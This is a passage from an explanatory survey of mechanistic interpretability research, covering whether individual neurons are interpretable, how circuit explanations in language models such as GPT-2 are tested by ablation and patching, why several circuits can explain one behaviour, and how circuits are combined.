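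Some of the neurons' descriptions fit their groups only loosely. A neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Both may still be doing something sensible here. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons knowing which groups they hoped to find, and left out 234 others that had also passed the test of influence. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

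In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, argues that he and Olah misread the original evidence for superposition. They had assumed that the network spread its car feature over several dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no published circuit in which later layers do recover a feature spread this way.

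Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but he finds 99–100% of them easy to interpret in the new version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. If networks combined unrelated features when they lacked capacity, we would instead expect the smallest versions to mix unrelated features the most.

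This is good evidence that the disorder in InceptionV1's late layers was not inevitable. The case of 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron, is less clear. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape common to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues considered and rejected a shared feature in 2020 because visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Someone could test the V-shape explanation as the team tested curves, by drawing V shapes that look like neither cats nor cars and by finding cats and cars without the V.

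Cammarata's main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts the two signs, or poles, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that he started at OpenAI, only 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure, but that project used weaker tools and an older model.

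Much depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and he advises against taking the score too seriously. He thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise when a neuron extends to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He is surely right that a history like this is less troubling than arbitrary packing, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of the 25 relations. A later neuron that completes a spelling and one that recognises home repairs would need to treat "iy" and "do it yourself" differently, so a weight from this neuron could still serve more than one purpose.

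Other researchers in the same news report are unimpressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's, because researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about what they compute together.

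### How many neurons matter at once

Goodfire followed the essay with a more systematic study. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The team ablated (removed the contribution of) the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

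They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a description of each. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would activate in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. It also used them to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. In a third test, the descriptions made it possible to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

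The first of these tests is fairly easy. A neuron that responds to the Titanic will rarely respond to random text, so a description of just "ships" might do nearly as well. Recovering ablation damage is a much better test, because the simulated activations have to be useful to the rest of the network. It is a weaker version of the test of the artificial curve detectors, with the description in place of the Python program. But the recovery test covers only strong activations, and doesn't show whether anyone can derive the description from the neuron's incoming weights.

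*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), then checked whether the 92.2% figure holds in other models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use mixture-of-experts, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to about 6 in Qwen3.

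The group also pointed out that Tigges and colleagues had left one expert untouched, the one that is active for every token. With that expert included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the original rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

For understanding a network piece by piece, the number of neurons needed matters more than their share of the network. Verb agreement can take only 200 neurons when predicting a token takes hundreds of thousands, because the verb experiment tested a single choice between two words and held everything else at its average. Most of what a model computes on a sentence has nothing to do with whether the verb is singular. Narrow questions can therefore have small circuits even if the model's behaviour as a whole takes very large ones, and someone who starts with a small circuit and works outward will run into the large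 ones quite soon.

### What a neuron adds

Most studies label a neuron by what activates it, but *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what the neuron contributes to the model's output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation, so it may have many triggers but only one effect.

One example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that activates both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about the author of a Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic judging by its inputs, but it makes the word "John" more likely in both cases (the program is called John the Ripper). An automatic description based on the neuron's activations did not mention John.

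Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network when moved to other layers. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

If this holds up, it removes much of the original difficulty. A weight between two neurons would stand for at most five relations instead of 25, because there is one meaning on the output side and five possible triggers on the input side. However, the 1% figure covers only concepts contributed at the same time. It would not count a neuron that contributed one concept in some texts and an unrelated one in others, which is possible because activations can be positive or negative.

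Neurons also have some practical uses. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Selected neurons also worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

Linsefors suggests that these findings can be reconciled with superposition if it occurs in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons. This is plausible because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, which all write into a stream of 4,096 numbers. That is too few for each neuron to have its own direction, so the stream has to be compressed. There is much less pressure to compress information in the neurons, and Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would cause too much interference for the network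 to compute reliably. On this view, researchers could use neurons as units inside MLP layers but would still need something like learned features for what passes between layers. Attention heads, which use the same stream, would remain a problem either way.

### Whether the answer depends on the text

All of these results describe neurons on some collection of text, and a different collection might give different results. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters a great deal for Goodfire's two studies. People want to understand models largely to anticipate strange behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Descriptions based on ordinary text may be accurate for that text but fail in the situations where people need them. testingthewaters suggests trying prompts with new patterns that a model must learn on the spot, gibberish, tokens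 known to cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

Tests by inneratom-ai on two mixture-of-experts models make this concern more concrete. Neurons in such models look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but researchers measure this on the tokens that the router sends to each expert. When the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the text first. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends less on the token.

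The objection applies just as much to the alternatives. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a collection of text, and parameter decomposition estimates a piece's importance on a particular set of inputs. Neurons have one advantage, because they exist before anyone chooses a dataset for interpreting the network. New text can show that a neuron's label is wrong without changing the neuron, whereas an autoencoder trained on new text may produce a different set of units.

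A direct comparison would be more informative than further measurements of the percentage of neurons that are clean. Researchers could label neurons, transcoder features and weight pieces in the same model, using the same text and the same effort, and make no changes to the labels afterward. They could then ask people or models to predict, from the labels and connections alone, how ablating a unit or changing a weight affects the model on the kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. They would also have to count what each method leaves unexplained, meaning the error nodes for transcoders and the weak activations for neurons. If neuron labels predict the effects of interventions about as well as the other labels do, with a similar number of units, there is little reason to train a substitute. If they do well on single neurons but badly on connections, the neurons have readable labels but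 are still poor units for building circuits.

No study has yet made this comparison across all three. Arora and colleagues observe that *Circuit Tracing* did not run its tracing method on plain neurons, so nobody knows how much the transcoders added. The inneratom-ai group plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate, which should at least show whether other people see a single job in the units where he sees one.

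## Testing whether a circuit explanation is true

A circuit is a hypothesis about which parts of a network produce a behaviour and what each part does. Olah's team could check much of their account of the curve detectors by reading the weights. This check is harder in a language model, where attention changes from one text to the next and many components contribute a little to every prediction. Researchers therefore test these circuits mostly by intervention. They change some activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

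The classic example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so they called the task indirect object identification (IOI). A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured performance as the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

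### Ablation, patching and scrubbing

Suppose we suspect that a particular head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The simplest test, called zero ablation, is to set the head's output to zero and see whether the model still prefers "Mary". But as with the curve detectors, later components may not normally receive a value of zero, so zero ablation can damage the model in ways unrelated to names.

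Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, replacing a head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. Averaging preserves information that is constant across those sentences, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes information that varies, such as which name it is.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. A researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a corrupted version with different names, then copies the head's activation from the corrupted run into the original one. If the preference for Mary drops, the head's activation contained something relevant that differed between the two sentences. Copying in the other direction tests whether the head's original activation is enough to restore the right answer. Wang and colleagues also developed path patching, which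 limits the change to chosen routes through the network, such as the direct route from a head to the output.

These methods show that a part matters, but their results may fit several accounts of what it does. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test of the whole explanation. If we know what a part is supposed to track, we know which of its activations should be interchangeable. In the toy car detector, the window neuron should track only windows. When the network sees a photograph of a car, we should therefore be able to replace that neuron's activation with one from a house whose windows are equally clear, and the wheel activation with one from a bicycle, without changing the output. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps the explanation allows and measures how much of the behaviour survives. If performance falls, something the explanation treats as irrelevant matters.

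Passing this test means more for a specific explanation than for a vague one. The claim that everything in the network matters, for example, allows no swaps, so it passes automatically. The full test also takes a lot of compute because it treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*).

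### How GPT-2 small picks the name

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. They traced this procedure backward from the output to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

At the second "John", duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that the name has already appeared and record where. The induction heads depend on previous token heads, which store at each position what the preceding token was. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) move the information about John to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of the name mover heads away from him. The name movers then attend mainly to Mary and copy her name to the output. Negative name movers lower the right name's score, perhaps because this limits the penalty for confident mistakes. Backup name movers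 mostly take over when the regular ones are ablated.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average, they give the right name 59% of their attention. When Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' fixed weights, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching the route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers shifted attention back toward John, as expected if the S-inhibition heads normally suppress attention to that name. The evidence for the duplicate token and induction heads is weaker because the team ran out of time to check some of their weights.

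The circuit also led to a prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that people could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' analysis did not cover. But the prediction could have failed, and it concerned sentences unlike those used to find the circuit.

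### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually summarise how well a circuit works on its own with a faithfulness score. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define it as

F = (m(C) − m(0)) / (m(M) − m(0)).

Here *m* is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference. m(M) is the full model's score, m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and m(0) is the score when everything is ablated. If the full model scores 4.0, the circuit 3.5 and the fully ablated network 0.4, then

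F = (3.5 − 0.4) / (4.0 − 0.4) = 3.1 / 3.6 = 0.86.

Subtracting m(0) excludes the performance that the fully ablated network already has without the circuit. If m(0) were 3.0, the same circuit would have a faithfulness of only 0.5. The score can exceed 1 if the parts left out mostly work against the behaviour, and it is negative if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated network.

Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with the full model without subtracting m(0). The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87% of it. They left the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. The 87% therefore depends heavily on the MLP layers as well as the circuit's 26 heads.

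High faithfulness does not show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. Imagine a model with two identical circuits for the task, which gives the right answer if either of them works. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, but an explanation that mentions only one has missed half of the mechanism. This is why Wang and colleagues also asked for completeness. Let K be any set of parts in the circuit. Removing K from the circuit and removing it from the full model should leave similar scores:

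m(C without K) ≈ m(M without K), for every K.

In the imaginary model, let K be the entire circuit we know about. The left side is then the score of an empty circuit, while the right side is still high because the other circuit is intact.

Trying every subset K of a circuit isn't feasible, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Marks and colleagues use a quicker test that covers only one subset, the whole circuit. They ablate it and compute the faithfulness of what remains. Arora and colleagues do the same in their work on neurons, where a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a "completeness" of 0. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) also uses this test, noting earlier warnings that sampling too few subsets gives unreliable results.

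A circuit is minimal if it has no idle parts. For each part, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing the part changes the score once K is gone. K is needed for cases like the imaginary model, where damaging one of the two circuits has no effect until the other is gone.

The IOI circuit passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the score by only about 1% of the original logit difference. It did well on the completeness test when Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed whole groups of heads, but it failed when they built K one step at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible. The two scores then differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

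They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was at least as faithful as the full circuit, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46, but it failed the completeness test even on the easier choices of K. Testing only faithfulness would therefore have given no reason to prefer the more complete circuit.

Even a modest faithfulness score can require more parts than people want to inspect. Marks and colleagues examined a circuit for verb agreement by hand in Pythia-70M, a small model. They limited the circuit to 86 nodes to keep the work manageable, and its faithfulness was 0.21. The pathways they found may well be real, but the circuit they inspected accounted for only about a fifth of the behaviour.

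### The score depends on the ablation

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit with other reasonable methods. Wang and colleagues described the circuit as a set of edges (connections between heads) but ablated entire heads. Ablating edges matches the hypothesis better, and it raised the median score to well over 100%. Scores were lower when Miller and colleagues patched in activations from corrupted sentences instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position in the sentence instead of only those the circuit leaves out. Depending on the combination of methods, scores could be above 100% or below zero.

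A circuit's score, which is its logit difference as a percentage of the model's, also depends on whether we average over sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging before dividing gives 4/4.5, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by dividing first, and also found that the circuit's score varied widely from sentence to sentence, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average partly because sentences where its logit difference is too high offset those where it is too low.

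Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose program is known exactly because a compiler generated its weights. One of its connections carries only information about each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection belongs in the circuit, but patching replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Similarly, zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for the components that make it output a name at all, while mean ablation tests only for those that determine which name. A faithfulness score is therefore incomplete without a description of the ablation.

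*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example where the choice of ablation method reverses the conclusion. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to choose between two capital cities, and selected the 12 neurons whose removal did the most damage. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions, and the neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Judged by these results, the 12 neurons look like a circuit for knowing capitals.

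But replacing the neurons' activations with those from a question about a different country had almost no effect, because the neurons put out nearly the same values whatever the question. The answer depends on this constant signal, but nothing indicates that it contains information about Paris. The usual control, removing random neurons, could not have revealed this, because it only shows that the chosen neurons matter more than others.

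### Several explanations for one behaviour

A harder problem is that several explanations can pass the test even when the method is fixed. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether circuit explanations are identifiable in this sense, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

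Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", and accept either. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so it makes sense to ask which one the network uses.

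Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had on average about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They then started from the two algorithms instead and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. To test a match, they copied those neurons' activations from one run into another and checked that the output changed exactly as the algorithm would predict. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Choosing the smallest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one, and making the layers wider increased the number of explanations enormously.

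The task may partly explain the scale of this result. Apart from added noise, an XOR network receives only four different inputs, which don't constrain an explanation very much. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Real language models have to use their parts for far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but reasonably ask anyone who believes this to show why.

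In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2, using the IOI task. Their method learns a set of edges that can do the task with all the others set to zero. After finding one circuit, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, but each chose the right name every time. They then found 20 good circuits, and one with just three edges. None of those three edges was essential, since the search could find another good circuit without it.

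*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggested that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. Chen and colleagues' two circuits both look complete on the quick test, because removing either one reduces the model's accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing between two names would give. Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model runs normally.

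In their experiment, removing the first circuit left more than 90% of the second in place, along with the rest of the model, yet the model failed. Unless the few shared edges were crucial, the second circuit works only when nearly everything else is switched off. The search may have assembled connections that can do the task in isolation, rather than found the ones that do it in the intact model. Either way, perfect accuracy in isolation is poor evidence that a circuit is the model's mechanism.

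Groups of neurons show a similar ambiguity under less artificial conditions. In Cammarata's essay on clean neurons, a large model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Yavuz tried to find out how much of such a group is necessary, using three small models and questions that, like the riddle, require two steps. Patching in the activations of 12 neurons from a question whose answer is Simba usually moved the model's preference from Scar to Simba, while patching random neurons never did.

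Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one model, four of the 12 neurons were enough for the Lion King question. Across the three models, the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was more common when the model was initially unsure of its answer. Patching in activations from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disruption rather than from information about Simba.

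Two different circuits for the same task can both be real. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes run more than one algorithm for a task in parallel, in which case it is a mistake to present either circuit as the whole explanation. Different examples of what we call one task may also need different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits found on different variants of a task, such as IOI sentences with three people, and circuits from one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of IOI variants, neither circuit worked on the other variant's sentences in any of the three models tested.

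The choice of unit also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of whole components are consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, because circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. A diagram of whole components may therefore show little that is particular to the task it is named after, and a diagram of neurons may combine parts that seldom work together.

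### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and analysed the data with the standard methods of the time. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions. The researchers had tested so many locations that some passed the statistical test by chance, and they published the result to warn others to correct for this.

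*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. The equivalent of a dead salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper lists earlier studies in which sparse autoencoders found features that looked interpretable in random transformers, and others in which methods for matching networks to algorithms succeeded on random networks. In its own demonstration, probes on a version of the language model BERT with random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive more accurately than guessing.

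The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on many random networks. Suppose the explanation of the real network gets a score T, and the same method applied to B random networks gets at least T in k cases. The p-value, which measures how surprising the real score would be if the method were only picking up what random networks also provide, is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, of which three do as well as the real one, p = 4/101, or about 0.04.

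The film-review finding failed this test. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none beat the random networks by a statistically significant amount. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The test separates what the network has computed from what it was given, so a layer can contain the information and still fail. Much of that information is already present in the representations of individual words and remains after they pass through random layers.

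A random network is a weak baseline, as the paper says. If an explanation of a trained network scores higher than explanations of a random one, this shows that training produced something the method can find, but the explanation may still be wrong. An incorrect account of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 could easily score higher than any account of a random network. A more useful comparison is with a network that lacks only the mechanism being explained, such as a model with one block of layers reset or a copy saved partway through training.

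### What a verified circuit is

To choose between explanations that all pass, researchers need an intervention for which the explanations predict different outputs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal parts, A and B, both copy the input, X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. A circuit with only A, one with only B and one with both are all perfectly faithful, and preferring small circuits doesn't help researchers choose between the first two. But if they set A to 1 while X is 0, the system outputs 1, whereas the circuit with only B predicts 0 and is therefore wrong. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, which leaves the circuit with both.

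This works because we already know what to intervene on. In a large model, a second pathway may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody can list the alternatives in advance. The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that the evidence still allows, along with the uncertainty in the scores. This recommendation does not apply to exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

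Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, had already turned several of the requirements into statistical tests. These check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits deliberately built into a model came close to the ideal, which is some evidence that the tests measure the right thing. Circuits discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The researchers could remove 20% of the edges from two of the circuits with little effect.

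*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls for clearer rules about what each kind of result supports. It argues that because every finding depends on how it was measured, researchers should treat their choice of unit as a hypothesis. It also calls on them to show separately that the model uses the information they found, what operation each part performs, how the parts depend on one another, and what stays the same under other conditions or in other models.

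The distinction circuit studies most often blur is between showing that a component matters and showing that it has a particular role. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region stops a finch from singing, but finches with permanent damage there recover their song. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions that could function without the silenced one. Ablating an attention head may similarly disrupt later layers that could function without it. To establish a role, researchers should say in advance which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

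These rules make it easier to see what a study has left open, though they don't specify how many alternatives to rule out. For the IOI circuit, attention patterns, weights and the effects of patching strongly support the claim that the name movers copy names. But the claim that the 26 heads account for the behaviour failed the hardest completeness test. It makes more sense to call particular claims about a circuit verified than to call the entire diagram verified.

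A claim is verified, in this sense, if it has passed intervention tests that it could have failed, with the inputs, the ablation and the alternatives all stated. It can still be wrong about other inputs, and it is much weaker than a mathematical guarantee. It also describes a part under the conditions of the test, often with the rest of the network held at average values. Anyone who wants to build on the name movers needs to know whether they behave the same way when the activity around them changes.

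## Joining circuits into larger ones

Suppose researchers have verified a circuit that detects windows and another that combines windows and wheels into cars. Before treating them as one larger circuit, they need to know that the car circuit reads the window circuit's output, and that nothing else in the network interferes with that output before it is read. They also need to know that each circuit works on the inputs it gets when the two are joined. A window detector tested only on houses may respond weakly to the curved windows of cars, and the car circuit would then receive values it was never tested on.

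Olah's proposal depends on this step, but experiments on joining are much rarer than experiments on single circuits, and their results are mixed.

### Two attention heads that continue a repeated sequence

The clearest example of joining circuits in a language model involves only two attention heads. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A head called an induction head then makes the model more likely to continue with "Sally".

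A head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier position. It attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query and copies information from them. If the keys described only the word at each position, the second "Aunt" would match the first "Aunt", and the head would copy "Aunt", which would not help.

A previous token head in an earlier layer solves this problem. It attends from each word to the one before and copies that word's identity forward, so the position of "Sally" now also holds the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". The induction head computes its keys from this information. For the current position *n* and an earlier position *i*, the match is roughly

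score(*n*, *i*) = query(word *n*) · key(word *i* − 1),

which is highest where the word before position *i* is the same as the current word. At the second "Aunt", the best match is therefore the position of "Sally", and the induction head copies "Sally" to the output.

This join meets all the requirements fairly well. The induction head reads what the previous token head writes, and the previous token head does the same thing on almost any text. The pair works even on nonsense. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tests which heads in GPT-2 medium are induction heads by using random tokens followed by the same tokens again. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, so a head that attends to the right place must be matching tokens.

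A model's loss normally falls smoothly during training, but Sawant and Krejčí report that induction heads form very suddenly, with a sharp drop in error that appears as a bump in the loss curve. The suddenness makes sense if neither head is much use without the other, since information about the previous word does little for the model until a later head uses it. Researchers held chosen activations fixed throughout training and found three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change.

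Induction heads show that a network can combine simple parts cleanly. However, researchers identified the two heads as a pair, so the example doesn't show that studying each head separately would have been enough to predict what they do together.

### The same parts in a different task

A circuit that works only on the task where researchers found it gives them little to build on. Merullo and colleagues tested whether circuits carry over between tasks by comparing indirect object identification (IOI) with a task about coloured objects. The prompt for the coloured objects task starts with a solved example to show the format. It then says that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and GPT-2 medium has to name the colour of the pencil.

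The researchers traced both tasks backward from the output by path patching and kept the most important 2% of heads for each. The two circuits contained 32 different heads, and 25 of them (78%) appeared in both. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how the movers select that answer. In IOI, inhibition heads turn the movers away from the repeated name, while in the colour task, "content gatherer" heads direct them toward the object in the question. When the researchers stopped three of the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to random heads made no difference.

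GPT-2 medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, although it always named one of the three colours. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and slightly hurt performance. Merullo and colleagues therefore made these heads, and one negative mover head, attend to the two wrong colours. This should make the mover heads attend less to those colours if the inhibition heads affect them as they do in IOI. It did, and accuracy rose to 93.7% with no new mistakes.

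This intervention is a good test of the connection between the inhibition heads and the movers, because an account based on names correctly predicted what would happen with colours. It is not a way to improve the model, because the researchers had to know the right answers to choose where the heads should attend. The result for the negative mover is less informative, because that head lowers the score of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong answers was bound to help. But changing only the inhibition heads still raised accuracy to 81.5%.

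The experiment also shows why knowing that a part is present isn't enough. The inhibition heads had the right connection to the movers, but in the colour task they received inputs that made them attend to the wrong places. A diagram of the IOI circuit would not have shown this.

Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task because they had noticed that it was similar to IOI, and they found much less overlap elsewhere. A circuit for choosing a year later than a given one shared only three of its 18 components with IOI. In a preliminary check on larger models, IOI and the colour task shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large, but none in GPT-2 XL. Several of the XL heads still acted as movers in both tasks, so the description of what a mover does carried over better than the list of heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes from studies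 like this that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

### Merging circuits

Most circuits for language tasks run from the prompt to the next word. Two of them are hard to put in sequence, because the first ends where the model's computation ends. Researchers have instead mostly merged circuits by taking their union, which keeps every part that appears in either one, and tested what the result can do.

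In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. Given A B C, "echo" produces A B C C, "repeat" produces A B C A B C, and "reverse" produces C B A. For each operation, they searched for the smallest set of neuron activations that preserved the model's output when all other activations were held at average values.

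The union of the repeat and reverse circuits got 78% of echo problems right, though neither circuit could do the task alone. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. However, nobody could have predicted the result from what the two circuits do, since repeating A B C and then reversing it gives C B A C B A, which is not the correct answer for echo. The full model is over 95% accurate on echo. The union leaves more of the model switched on than either circuit does, which may account for some of the gain.

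Unions also lost abilities. The reverse circuit was 96% accurate at reversing, but its union with the circuit for "swap", which exchanges the first and last symbols, was only 45% accurate. Part of this loss may occur because everything outside a union stays at its average values for one of the two tasks, and these may be wrong for the other. A circuit that works in one setting can fail in another even if all its parts are still there.

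Arithmetic with two steps comes closer to a join in sequence. In (61 − 45) × 45, the model has to keep the 16 from the subtraction in a form that the multiplication can use. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the union of the circuits for the two steps approximates the circuit for the whole problem. This suggests that the same connections matter in both cases, but showing that one circuit feeds the other would require finding the model's representation of the 16, replacing it with that of another number and checking that the answer changes accordingly. The study also found that further training on a task changed the connections in a circuit two to three times as much as the components, so a list of components can stay nearly the same while the connections between them change.

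In *CircuitTree*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) merged far more circuits, starting with 39 from HuBERT, a speech model. Each circuit detects one English vowel or consonant. Plain unions did much worse than the separate circuits. Some circuits kept 2–3% of the weights and others 15–20%, so the denser ones dominated the union. Weights that helped one circuit could also harm another.

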